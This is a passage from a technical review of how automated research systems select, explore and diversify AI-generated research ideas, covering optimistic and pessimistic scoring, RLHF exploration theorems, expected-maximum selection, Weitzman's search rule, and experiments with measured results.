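In the second stage, a coding agent implements the selected hypothesis on top of the existing method's code, runs the experiment and adds the result to the record. A hypothesis that beats the existing method moves to the third stage, where agents run further experiments and write a paper. Each idea cost about $5 to generate, each test about $20 plus an hour of GPU time, and each run of the third stage about $150.

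The system generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which only 21 (1.9%) improved on existing methods. The best of them raised accuracy at identifying the faulty agent from 16.7% to 47.5% on one of two test sets, language-model speed from 190.25 to 193.90 words or word pieces per second, and a standard measure of text-detection accuracy from 0.800 to 0.863. These gains were measured in experiments, whereas most idea-generation studies have no experimental results.

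They are weaker evidence for optimism itself. For comparison, Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task and report a success rate of effectively zero. At the 1.9% rate of the selected ideas, 300 random ones would have produced about six successes, so the selection method probably helped. But the comparison doesn't show which of the three scores was responsible. Measuring the effect of the exploration score would require a run with κ = 0, which they do not report.

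The exploration value is also a language model's judgment, not a width calculated from data. Nothing ensures that an idea's true value lies within the resulting bounds, so the guarantee of losing at most 2b(o) doesn't apply. A reviewer with conventional taste might give low exploration values to the ideas it understands least.

Even testing an idea can give a misleading result. Experts who examined 300 failed tests found that about 60% had ended early because of implementation errors. Such failures show little about whether the idea was good, so if the system counts them as evidence against the idea, it may abandon a good direction because of a bug. This could be a bigger problem for unconventional ideas if a coding agent has fewer examples to work from.

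Weng and colleagues recommend this kind of large-scale testing for tasks with quick feedback. They consider it impractical for work such as synthesizing drugs or training large models from scratch, where testing ideas would be too expensive if only a few percent succeeded.

### A tree search that rewards surprise

The exploration bonus in *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) depends on how many tests the system has run, as in the original bandit rule. The system receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data, writes and runs code to test it, then uses the results to propose more hypotheses.

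The system rewards surprise, which it measures by repeatedly asking the language model whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. With GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues asked 30 times at each stage. Suppose 24 of the 30 answers are "true" beforehand and only 3 are "true" afterwards. Starting from a uniform prior, their formula gives an average belief of 25/32, or 0.78, before the test and 28/62, or 0.45, after it. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the reward is 1. With 9 "true" answers afterwards, the belief would have fallen only to 0.55 and the reward would have been 0.

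The hypotheses form a tree in which each new one builds on the results along its branch. To decide which branch to extend, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, and compares hypotheses by

average surprise in the branch + C × √(2 ln N(parent) / N(branch))

where N counts visits and C sets the strength of exploration. With C = 1, the second term is the bonus of Auer and colleagues. The search also limits how many new hypotheses it can attach to any one point, with a limit that rises as visits accumulate.

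Agarwal and colleagues gave each search method a budget of 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, from fields including biology and economics. With GPT-4o, the tree search found 5% to 29% more surprising hypotheses than the competing methods and came first on 17 datasets. About two-thirds of its surprising discoveries also surprised people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field.

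Agarwal and colleagues also tested a greedy search, which they describe as the same tree search with C = 0. Comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the exploration term, and the results are mixed. Greedy search found fewer surprises with GPT-4o, but there was no difference within the budget with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They suspect that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, and they expect greedy search to fall behind with a larger budget. If they are right about duplicates, much of the benefit of exploration with GPT-4o came from avoiding them, and less from finding neglected branches with high rewards.

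A February 2026 revision made the search somewhat less broad, after Agarwal and colleagues found that the original version built wide, shallow trees of fairly simple hypotheses. The new rule compares each hypothesis with its own follow-ups and concentrates on chains that have already done well. It still uses a confidence bonus, but the 5% to 29% gains come from the original version.

Surprise also differs from r\*, since a surprising result can be unimportant. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the hypotheses from the surprise-driven search an average of 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness. When the search used the language model's own ratings of interest as the reward, the averages were 0.74 and 0.78. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. It could also mean that searching for surprise did little to make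 the findings more valuable.

### Optimism without a separate width

These systems choose among ideas that a language model has already written. Other methods build optimism into the policy's training, so that it writes unfamiliar responses more often. In online preference learning, the policy writes responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and the policy is updated on that choice before the next round.

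Xie and colleagues show why this kind of feedback may not be enough by itself. They analyze online direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, in a case with only two possible responses. The policy starts from a reference model that almost never produces the better response, so that response may never appear in a comparison. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.01, the policy can stay at least 0.125 below the best achievable objective value for more than 130,000 rounds. The probability of this does not shrink as β falls, and the number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/β.

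The remedy adds a term to the training loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model. This moves probability toward responses that the reference model rarely writes, while the rest of the loss keeps the policy consistent with the comparisons so far. The number of rounds needed for a good policy then depends on how well a single, ideally chosen set of responses could cover everything the policies under consideration might write, and it no longer grows exponentially with 1/β. The guarantee also requires that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the best policy is among those under consideration.

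The experimental evidence is preliminary. After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 and 27.2 on two chat benchmarks with the optimistic term, and 27.3 and 24.9 without it. Xie and colleagues caution that repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use one training objective for both optimism and pessimism. Confidence widths are very difficult to construct for large neural networks, so their method avoids them. It chooses the reward model r that minimizes

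ℓ(r) − sign × α × J\*(r)

Here ℓ(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, and J\*(r) is the highest value, after the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve if r were correct. The sign is +1 when new comparisons will arrive and −1 when the data are fixed. Suppose two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, but one gives a rarely tested response a very high score. The method picks that model when the sign is plus, which makes the policy more likely to try the response, and picks the other model when the sign is minus.

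Adding the same amount to every score in a Bradley–Terry reward model could increase J\* without changing the model's fit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average score to be zero over a fixed distribution of responses. They prove guarantees for both signs when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For research ideas, their method would remove the need for an explicit b, but the plus sign would still be appropriate only if new judgments of the ideas arrived during training.

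### When greedy sampling explores enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) proves that an optimistic bonus is sometimes unnecessary in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method fits a model to the comparisons collected so far, finds the best policy for that model under a KL penalty, samples from the policy, and repeats. Its total loss after T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T, as it does for the best optimistic methods under the Bradley–Terry model.

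Greedy sampling in this sense doesn't always produce the response with the highest estimate, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's probability for any response is between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times the reference model's. With β = 1, a response keeps at least 37% of its probability under the reference model, however low its estimate is. Continued sampling will therefore produce some underrated responses and correct their estimates, if the reference model writes them often enough.

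With a weaker penalty, this protection is no longer assured. Wu and colleagues' bound on the total loss contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1. They leave open whether a factor this large is necessary. Their result is consistent with the warning from Xie and colleagues, although the two algorithms sample responses somewhat differently. Ordinary sampling can explore enough under a strong penalty but may fail under a weak one. In simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as optimistic methods but had slightly higher losses.

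The theorem has other conditions that research ideas may not meet. One of the candidate models must describe the true preferences exactly. If the comparisons reflect citations, and citations systematically undervalue some kind of idea, the method will learn to undervalue it too. The online result also requires a new comparison from the true source of preferences in every round, which a fixed reward model cannot supply.

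Wu and colleagues also prove a result for fixed data, but it requires the data to cover the ideas that the reference model generates, and unconventional ideas are by definition the ones the data cover poorly. If the reference model generates a kind of idea 100 times as often as it appears on each side of the recorded comparisons, the coverage factor in their bound is at least 10,000, and the amount of data required grows in proportion to that factor.

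In practice, the theorem's guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Scientific Thinker, the idea-generating policy of Tong and colleagues, has win rates between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, but its β was 0.001, so the factor exp(1/β) in the guarantee has 435 digits.

A group could choose β = 1 instead, but training would then have little effect on which ideas the policy proposes. If the reference model writes an idea like C once in 10,000 proposals, the trained policy would write it at most about once in 3,700. Greedy sampling could meet the theorem's guarantee while almost never proposing C, because the theorem measures loss against the best policy under the KL penalty.

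## The case for choosing a varied set of ideas

Pessimistic and optimistic methods both score each idea separately and choose the highest-scoring. But if a group can test five ideas and will build only on the best one, the five with the highest scores may not be a good set to test. Testing a second promising idea adds little if it would probably succeed or fail along with the first. An idea with a mediocre estimate may be worth including because it has some chance of being excellent.

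### Expected value and expected maximum

A group that can pursue only one idea should choose the one with the highest expected value and ignore the widths, provided that the group is risk-neutral and its probabilities already correct for the optimizer's curse. A risk-neutral group is indifferent between a certain 6 points and an even chance of 4 or 8. Subtracting b would count the same doubt twice, and adding b would reward an idea for information that the group will never use.

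The widths matter once the group can run a second test and keep the better result. If half of each width is again the standard deviation of a normal error, idea A has an expected value of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and idea C has 5.5 and 1.25. If the group tests A and a second, independent idea just like it, the better of the two averages about 6.14. If it tests A and C instead, the average rises to about 6.30, although C has the lower estimate. C beats A about 35% of the time, often by a wide margin, and when it doesn't, the group still has A. C remains a better second test than another idea like A as long as C's estimate is above about 4.9.

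The advantage of uncertain ideas grows with the number of tests. The expected value of the best result is:

| Independent ideas tested | All like A | All like C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 6.21 |
| 5 | 6.29 | 6.95 |
| 10 | 6.38 | 7.42 |

These figures assume the ideas are independent. If the ten ideas like C are variants of one proposal and their true values have a correlation of 0.9, the expected value of the best one falls to about 6.11, lower than for ten ideas like A. The ideas in the group therefore need to be uncertain for different reasons. A reward model error shared by the whole set would also reduce the benefit.

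*Hitting the High Notes* (Mehta, Nadav and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which ten of 20 candidates can be chosen. Ten candidates always score 1.1, and each of the other ten has a 10% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0. The reliable candidates have the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0, but the best of the ten risky ones scores more than 6.5 on average. One application the paper mentions is an agency that funds several competing vaccine proposals, knowing that only the best vaccine will be used.

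When ideas are independent, scoring them one at a time can still produce a good set. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, show that ranking by expected value can produce a set of k whose expected best is worse than the optimum by a factor of k. They propose ranking candidates by potential, which is the expected best of k independent attempts by the same candidate. Each row of the table above compares A and C by this score. For independent candidates, choosing the k with the highest potential always comes within a constant factor of the best possible set. If the sum of all k results matters, and not just the best one, the appropriate score is expected value.

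With normal errors, the potential score is the estimate plus a multiple of the width, as in optimism. The bonus is about 0.28b for two tests and 0.77b for ten, and it reaches the full b at about 27 tests. So a smaller version of the optimistic bonus can be worthwhile even if the test results are never used to update the reward model, because an uncertain idea may turn out to be the best. This only requires that the group can recognize the best result after testing.

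Scoring ideas one at a time doesn't measure how much they overlap. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that when a set's value depends on how many different perspectives its members bring, no method of scoring members individually can reliably pick a set that is close to optimal.

Mehta and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the popularity of tweets. Selecting tweets by a predicted upper quantile, a value that a tweet had only a modest chance of exceeding, worked better than selecting them by predicted average. A group could similarly train a reward model to predict an upper quantile of citations. Selecting ideas by that prediction would favor those with a chance of great success, without requiring a separate estimate of b.

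### Weitzman's rule for costly tests

A group that tests ideas one after another can stop when it finds a good one. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) derives the best order and stopping point for such a search. Its example is an organization that needs one cheaper production process and can develop either or both of two candidates. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7.

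Even so, the organization should develop omega first. If omega succeeds, the search ends, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is small, but most people would probably have started with alpha, because it is cheaper and quicker, and its payoff is higher on average and varies less.

Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price z. If we leave out interest, z is the number for which

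cost of the test = average of max(x − z, 0)

where x is the option's uncertain value. A searcher who already has a result worth exactly z gains nothing on average by testing the option. The rule is to test the option with the highest reservation price next, and to stop when the best result so far exceeds every remaining reservation price. Shifting probability around below z doesn't change z, because the searcher would not use such a result anyway. Spreading out the high values raises z, so uncertainty moves an option up the order.

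For the three invented ideas, the reservation prices depend strongly on the cost of a test:

| Idea | Test costs 0.1 points | Test costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| C | 6.78 | 4.70 |
| D | 8.28 | 6.20 |

When each test deducts little from the score, the group tries D and then C and stops, as it would under optimism. When each test deducts 1 point, the group tries D and then A, and stops at 6 without testing C. A moves ahead of C once the deduction passes about half a point. Uncertainty therefore favors an unconventional idea only if the deduction for testing it is fairly small.

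The rule also assumes that testing an option, which Weitzman calls opening a box, reveals its true value. But a pilot study may leave a research idea's value almost as uncertain as before, and asking the same reward model for another score would reveal nothing about it. Weitzman lists other assumptions that research often violates: the values are independent, the searcher opens one box at a time, and nobody abandons a project halfway. If the searcher can open only some of the boxes, the rule doesn't determine which ones to open. With a single test, for example, alpha is the right choice.

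In Weitzman's model, the searcher must also open a box before taking what is in it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement and finds that both the order in which the searcher opens boxes and the point at which they stop can change. Similarly, a group might start a full study of a familiar idea without a pilot, because a pilot would be unlikely to change the group's plans.

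### Training for several possible rewards

Weitzman's rule and the potential score choose from a finished list. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the expected maximum to the training of the policy itself, so that it learns to write a varied set. They replace the single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions R, each representing a different possibility about which outputs are good. Training then maximizes

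E over R [ E over Y₁, …, Yₙ [ max R(Yᵢ) ] ]

In words, the policy writes n outputs, one randomly drawn reward function scores all of them, and only the highest score counts.

Suppose exactly one of two research directions is worthwhile, and each is equally likely to be. A policy that always proposes the first direction succeeds half the time, however many ideas it writes. A policy that proposes each direction half the time has at least one success 75% of the time with two ideas and 99.6% of the time with eight. The average reward per idea is one half for both policies, so ordinary training does not favor the varied one.

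When the possible reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different single answer, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy divides its output equally among those answers for any n of at least 2. When they are not equally likely, the best division depends on n. Their formula gives the following shares for three directions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%:

| Ideas per set | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
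|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% |

With only two ideas, covering the unlikely direction isn't worthwhile. With eight, it gets almost a quarter of the proposals.

This result requires both taking the maximum over n outputs and being uncertain about the reward. If there is only one reward function, a policy that always writes the highest-reward answer is optimal even when only the best of n counts. If there are many reward functions but training maximizes the average, they can be replaced by a single average reward function. During training, each output gets credit for the amount by which the maximum would fall without it. Two outputs that tie for the highest reward therefore get no credit, which removes the incentive to repeat a good idea.

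GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on several tasks. In one, a small network wrote sequences of whole numbers under two opposed reward functions. One gave 1 point if every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if every number had the opposite parity. The other reversed the signs. The two rewards average to zero, so the network learned nothing under standard training, but with the new method it learned to produce both kinds of answer.

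They also trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on 7,500 mathematics problems, using four reward functions, each of which accepted only correct answers within a different length range. Standard training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The new method produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. This variety could be shallow, however. One 4,245-character example repeats the same short calculation several times and adds remarks on the uses of complex numbers.

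The most relevant experiment used unreliable judges. Each mathematics problem had eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer. Each judge gave a response 1 point if it matched that judge's answer, and the policy didn't know which judges were right. The new method was more robust than standard training and than two pessimistic ways of combining the scores, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. It also did better on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition not used in training.

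This is evidence for variety when the right judge may be in the minority, but the task was almost impossible for the pessimistic methods. No response can match every judge when the judges disagree, so the minimum score is always 0. The mean minus the standard deviation is 0.32 for a correct answer that six judges support, but −0.11 if three support it and −0.21 if only one does. An answer that no judge supports gets 0, so it scores higher than a correct answer with minority support.

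For research ideas, the distribution could consist of reward models trained on different people's ratings, like those of Gu and colleagues. This method would train one policy, rather than one per rater, to write a set of ideas in which each rater finds something good. But training would still not reward the policy for proposing an idea like C unless at least one reward model scored it highly.

### Bonuses for being different

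A simpler way to get variety is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs, whatever their quality. At the optimum, an output's probability is proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus. Suppose there are two good ideas with a reward of 1, a thousand bad ones with a reward of 0, and τ is 0.2. Each good idea is then about 148 times as likely as each bad one, but 77% of the proposals are still bad because there are 500 times as many bad ideas.

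A diversity bonus depends on how much an output differs from others in the same batch. GX-Chen and colleagues examine a version that multiplies each output's reward by its average difference from the rest. For example, suppose there are two correct answers worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0, and any two different answers count as fully different. A policy that gives one correct answer 99% of the time and the other 1% is always right, but its average modified reward is about 0.02. A policy that splits its output equally between one correct answer and the wrong one is right half the time and averages 0.25, because the wrong answers make the correct ones differ more from the rest of the batch.

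Adding the bonus instead of multiplying by it reduces this distortion, but the result depends heavily on the weight, because a small weight may have no effect and a large one makes poor but unusual outputs optimal. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues avoids the problem because an output that is bad under every reward function never raises the maximum. But it needs a distribution over reward functions, which may be harder to obtain than a measure of difference.

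### Measured results and the loss of variety

A policy might stop proposing varied ideas because its reward model is wrong about the unusual ones. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, removed this cause by training on experimental results. Their system turns a language model's written idea into code, runs the experiment on GPUs and returns the measured performance.

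They used it on two problems. One was to improve a method for training a small language model to solve mathematics problems, where the starting method reached 48.0% accuracy. The other was to speed up the training of a language model with 124 million parameters, where the reward was one divided by the model's loss (its prediction error) after 25 minutes of training. Ideas that failed to run got a reward of 0 in both settings.

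Si and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with 256 ideas per round on the mathematics problem and 128 on the speed problem. On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best result in each round fluctuated without an upward trend. On the speed problem, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the best result did not improve either.

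Much of the rise in the average may have come from avoiding ideas that failed to run. The starting code for the speed problem had a loss of 3.255, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched the starting code, the growth in the share that ran, from 63% to 80%, would account for the whole rise. Si and colleagues found that ideas with long reasoning ran less often, and that the policy's reasoning became much shorter during training.

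The ideas also became much less varied. At the start of training on the speed problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round were versions of two simple changes, replacing one standard normalization layer with another and averaging the model's parameters during training. By the end, 119 were. This happened with measured rewards, so errors in a learned reward model cannot be the only cause of such a loss of variety. Training on average reward favors whatever works reliably, and a batch with 119 near-copies can have a good average but little chance of a higher maximum.

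Si and colleagues tried a diversity bonus that subtracted points for word overlap with the previous round's ideas. The overlap stayed steady, but performance was not markedly better than without the bonus. Neither adding earlier ideas to the prompt nor rewarding longer output clearly helped. They stopped all three trials early, so these results are preliminary.

An evolutionary search was more successful. It left the language models unchanged and put earlier results in their prompts. The first round contained only new ideas. In the second, half the batch recombined ideas that had beaten the starting method, and the other half had to be completely different from a sample of earlier ideas. The share reserved for new ideas then shrank each round. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student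 in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the speed problem, it cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reserving room for new ideas, because the search used stronger models (Claude-4.5-Opus, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5) than the policy in the reinforcement-learning runs, and Si and colleagues don't report a search without the reserved share. With GPT-5, the search beat the best of an equal number of independent ideas on the speed problem, but that could be due to the recombined half. The 69.4% result came from careful tuning of a simplification that Claude-4.5-Sonnet found early. Only Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving with more rounds.

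*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sorts the methods proposed in ten runs into families and reports a similar narrowing. Most runs settled on one family partway through, although those on privacy, faithfulness and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. The runs that settled gained only about a fifth of their final score afterwards, but late gains tend to be smaller in any search.

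### Rewarding the best of each kind

One remedy is to train for the maximum directly. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a policy on a single problem and need only one excellent solution, so they maximize

log E[exp(β × reward)]

where the average is over the policy's outputs. As β grows, the highest rewards dominate. Hahami and colleagues' optimistic score has the same exponential form, but there the average is over uncertainty about one output's reward. On a GPU programming task, the fastest program took 1,203 microseconds with this objective and 1,986 with ordinary average reward. Measured running times make this safe. With a fixed reward model, the same objective would put the most weight on the highest scores, including those of ideas like D.

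In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to suggest software improvements, using a reward model that had learned from the results of past code changes. During training, measures of variety in the suggestions' wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in their methods changed by 18% to 29%. This may explain why Si and colleagues' penalty for word overlap helped so little.

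More accurate reward models made the ideas more concentrated in a single family of methods. Zou and colleagues compared three reward models, which ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The most common family made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the resulting ideas, respectively. If one family really does score better on average, a more accurate reward model ranks it higher more consistently.

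Their correction labels each idea with its family of methods and lowers the rewards for ideas from families that usually score well. The best idea from each family in a batch keeps its full reward. On a public benchmark of improvements to language-model training, the largest family made up 62.1% of ideas after ordinary reinforcement learning, 64.3% with an entropy bonus and 33.5% with the correction. On data from a commercial recommender system, the entropy bonus reduced the largest family's share from 50.0% to 42.8%, and the correction reduced it to 34.1%.

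The correction also raises the rewards of most ideas from families that usually score badly, whether the reward model underrates those families or they deserve their low scores. Zou and colleagues checked the overall effect by implementing the ideas in the recommender system. The policy's top-ranked idea succeeded 68% of the time without the correction and 69% with it. At least one of its top three ideas succeeded 79% of the time without the correction and 83% with it.

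## Whether results return to the reward model

The choice between pessimism and optimism depends on whether anyone carries out the ideas and uses the results to correct the reward model. Pessimism's guarantee holds for a single choice made from old data, while optimism's becomes useful only over a series of tests with observed results. Training is easy to mistake for such a series, because the policy constantly tries new proposals and receives scores for them from the reward model.

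### Two activities called exploration

Researchers use "exploration" for two activities. One is searching for text that a frozen reward model scores highly, as a policy does when it samples many kinds of proposals and learns which ones score well, perhaps with an entropy bonus to keep the samples varied. The other is carrying out ideas to learn their true value.

Only carrying out ideas reduces the uncertainty about r\*. A frozen model's score depends on the text it receives and its fixed parameters, so a new score adds no evidence about the world. One pass through Scientific Thinker's 4,000 seed papers took 112,000 comparisons by the judge. The policy could learn a lot from these about which ideas the judge picks, but they did not reduce the uncertainty about each idea's true value.

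A judge that writes out its reasoning may answer the same question differently each time, and repeated queries can average out this kind of noise. If the judge prefers one idea in 70% of its answers, 10,000 queries will usually estimate that rate to within one percentage point, but they won't show whether the idea is better.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an algorithm that adds an optimistic bonus to online preference learning. The algorithm's total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, provided that each round yields a new preference generated from the true reward function under the Bradley–Terry model.

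If a group ran this algorithm with preferences from a frozen judge, and the judge's choices met the same mathematical conditions, the proof would still hold, with the judge's scores in place of the true values. It would guarantee finding a policy that is nearly optimal by the judge's scores, even where those scores are wrong. More thorough exploration of this kind can therefore lead to worse ideas, because it finds proposals like D sooner.

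The word "online" can cause similar confusion, because engineers often call training online when a policy learns from its own fresh outputs instead of a stored dataset. Scientific Thinker's training was online in that sense but offline with respect to r\*, since nobody carried out the proposals. The same is true of any single optimization run against a fixed reward model. A research program that carries out some of the ideas and retrains the reward model on the results is online with respect to r\*, but its feedback is often slow and expensive and covers only the ideas that somebody chose to try.

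Feedback is fastest when the research consists of short computer experiments. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an automated system that carries out hundreds of ideas in parallel. On a problem about training language models, more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude models ran. The system still chooses all the ideas in a batch before any of their results arrive, so each batch is an offline decision, although the sequence of batches is online.

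*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reduces the number of real experiments by training on experimental results predicted by a world model. This falls between offline and online learning, because only the real experiments supply new evidence. The predictions come from another learned model, and generating more of them cannot correct that model's mistakes.

Citations arrive much more slowly, since a proposal must first become a study and then a paper, which other researchers need time to use. Retraining on early counts could also do harm, because under the pairing rule of Tong and colleagues, a paper that will be influential in ten years but has no citations yet could be labeled the loser against a paper with 8. This would lower the scores of similar ideas.

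New evidence about a neglected area can still help considerably. Tong and colleagues trained one version of their 4-billion-parameter judge only on computer science papers, and it picked the more-cited physics paper in 60.6% of test pairs. The version trained on all fields did so in 74.1%. That version was also trained on more pairs overall, but it was only about 3 points better on computer science, so most of the improvement in physics probably came from the physics papers.

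### Ten rounds with A, C and D

The invented example can show how much it matters whether results return to the reward model. Suppose a group carries out one idea in each of ten rounds and adds up the true values. Every trial costs the same and reveals the idea's true value exactly. The idea's estimate then equals that value, and its width is zero. The group can repeat an idea and get the same value each time.

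If no results reach the reward model, the estimates and widths never change, so each rule makes the same choice ten times. Optimism and the greedy rule both pick D, worth 4.5, for a total of 45. Pessimism picks A, worth 6, for a total of 60.

If results return after each trial, the rules proceed as follows:

- Optimism tries D and then C, as in the shorter series of tests. C's value of 7.5 is above A's upper bound of 6.5, so the group stays with C. The total is 4.5 + 9 × 7.5 = 72.
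- Pessimism starts with A, which has the highest lower bound, 5.5. The result raises that bound to 6, so the group stays with A. The total is 10 × 6 = 60.
- The greedy choice starts with D, then moves to A, whose estimate of 6 is above C's 5.5. A's result confirms its estimate, and the group never tries C. The total is 4.5 + 9 × 6 = 58.5.

Optimism does less well if C turns out to be worth only 4. The group then tries D and C, goes back to A for the remaining eight rounds, and gets 4.5 + 4 + 8 × 6 = 56.5. The other two rules never try C, so their totals stay the same.

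| Rule | No results return | Results return, C worth 7.5 | Results return, C worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Greedy choice | 45 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Optimism | 45 | 72 | 56.5 |

With feedback, optimism scores 12 points more than pessimism if C is good and 3.5 points less if C is bad. If those are the only two possibilities, optimism has the higher average total whenever the chance that C is good exceeds about 23%. Optimism also needs enough rounds to make up the points lost by testing D. When C is good, its total equals pessimism's after two rounds and is higher after the third.

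Delay can remove this advantage. If the first result arrives only after the fifth round, optimism repeats D five times and then C five times, for a total of 60, the same as pessimism. A sensible group would try different ideas while waiting for results, but the simple rule cannot do this. The total is also 60 if optimism must try five separate ideas like D before reaching C.

The least realistic assumption is that ideas can be repeated. In practice, repeating C would mean running more projects of the same kind, which would vary in value. Results are also rarely exact. If a programming error made C look worthless in its first trial, the optimistic strategy would switch to A and never try C again. The pessimistic strategy gets the same total with or without feedback because it only produces results about A.

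### Whether offline data require pessimism

Pessimism does better in the first column of the table, where the reward model is fixed, only because D is among the candidates. If D were removed, optimism would choose C in every round and total 75, even with no feedback, while pessimism would still total 60. An uncertain idea can still be the best choice offline, where nothing can be learned from trying it.

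Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examine this question for a simple offline problem. The chooser has a fixed number of observations of each option and must pick one option, with no further data. They consider rules that pick the option with the highest

average reward + α / √n

where n is the number of observations of that option. A negative α gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy choice, and a positive α gives optimism.

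Xiao and colleagues compare the rules by their worst-case loss, which is the largest expected shortfall from the best option over all possible true values. No rule can guarantee a worst-case loss much below 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of the least-observed option. They prove that every α within the usual confidence range matches this limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. In this sense the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule has a substantially better worst case.

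A small change to the invented example shows why. Suppose A and C both have an estimate of 6, with widths of 0.5 and 2.5, so A's true value is between 5.5 and 6.5 and C's is between 3.5 and 8.5. Pessimism favors A and optimism favors C, but either choice can lose at most 3 points. Choosing A loses that much if A is worth 5.5 and C is worth 8.5, and choosing C does if C is worth 3.5 and A is worth 6.5.

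The rules can perform very differently on particular problems. According to Xiao and colleagues, pessimism does well if the data thoroughly cover at least one good option. Optimism does well if the data thoroughly cover every option worse than some good one, so that no bad option can look promising through lack of evidence. In their simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when the data concentrated on the best or the tenth-best option, and optimism did best when the data contained little about the top options and plenty about the rest.

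The condition for optimism is harder to meet. Xiao and colleagues consider a case where a random subset of the options has unlimited data and each of the others has one observation. Pessimism then has the smaller bound on its loss at least half the time when one of two options has unlimited data, and at least 99.6% of the time when five of ten do. These figures compare bounds, not actual losses, but in simulations pessimism also did better more often as the number of options grew.

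This argument for pessimism is reasonable if past researchers' choices had little to do with the quality of the ideas, stronger if they favored good ideas, and weaker if they systematically avoided some good ones. The comparison also counts only how often each rule has the smaller bound, not how much smaller it is. A group hoping for one exceptional result might accept a rule that usually does slightly worse.

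Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. Their proof uses pairs of mirror-image problems with two options, where the first option is better in one problem and the second in the other. A rule that leans toward the first option does very well on one problem and badly on its mirror image. For any rule, there are problems where its loss is arbitrarily many times that of another minimax-optimal rule. But the ratio can exaggerate the practical difference, because both losses here become tiny as the data accumulate.

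Justifying a preference for pessimism requires another criterion, which divides a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value if that option is already known. Pessimism keeps this ratio below a constant times √(ln n) on every problem, where n is now the total number of observations. The optimistic and greedy rules have no such limit.

Dividing the loss by the difficulty greatly changes how much an overlooked idea counts. If the difficulty is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of observations, it is 0.01 for a best option with 10,000 observations and 0.5 for one with four. A loss of 0.1 then counts as 10 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The criterion therefore gives very little weight to missing a good unconventional idea, though it doesn't assume that such ideas are bad.

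This weighting makes sense for judging whether a chooser used the available data well, since nobody can reliably recognize an excellent idea from four observations, but less sense for a group trying to find ideas that others have neglected. Xiao and colleagues say their result characterizes pessimism, which helps when the data contain enough information to predict the best option's value. They note that the optimality result in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* also weights problems, by a measure of the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

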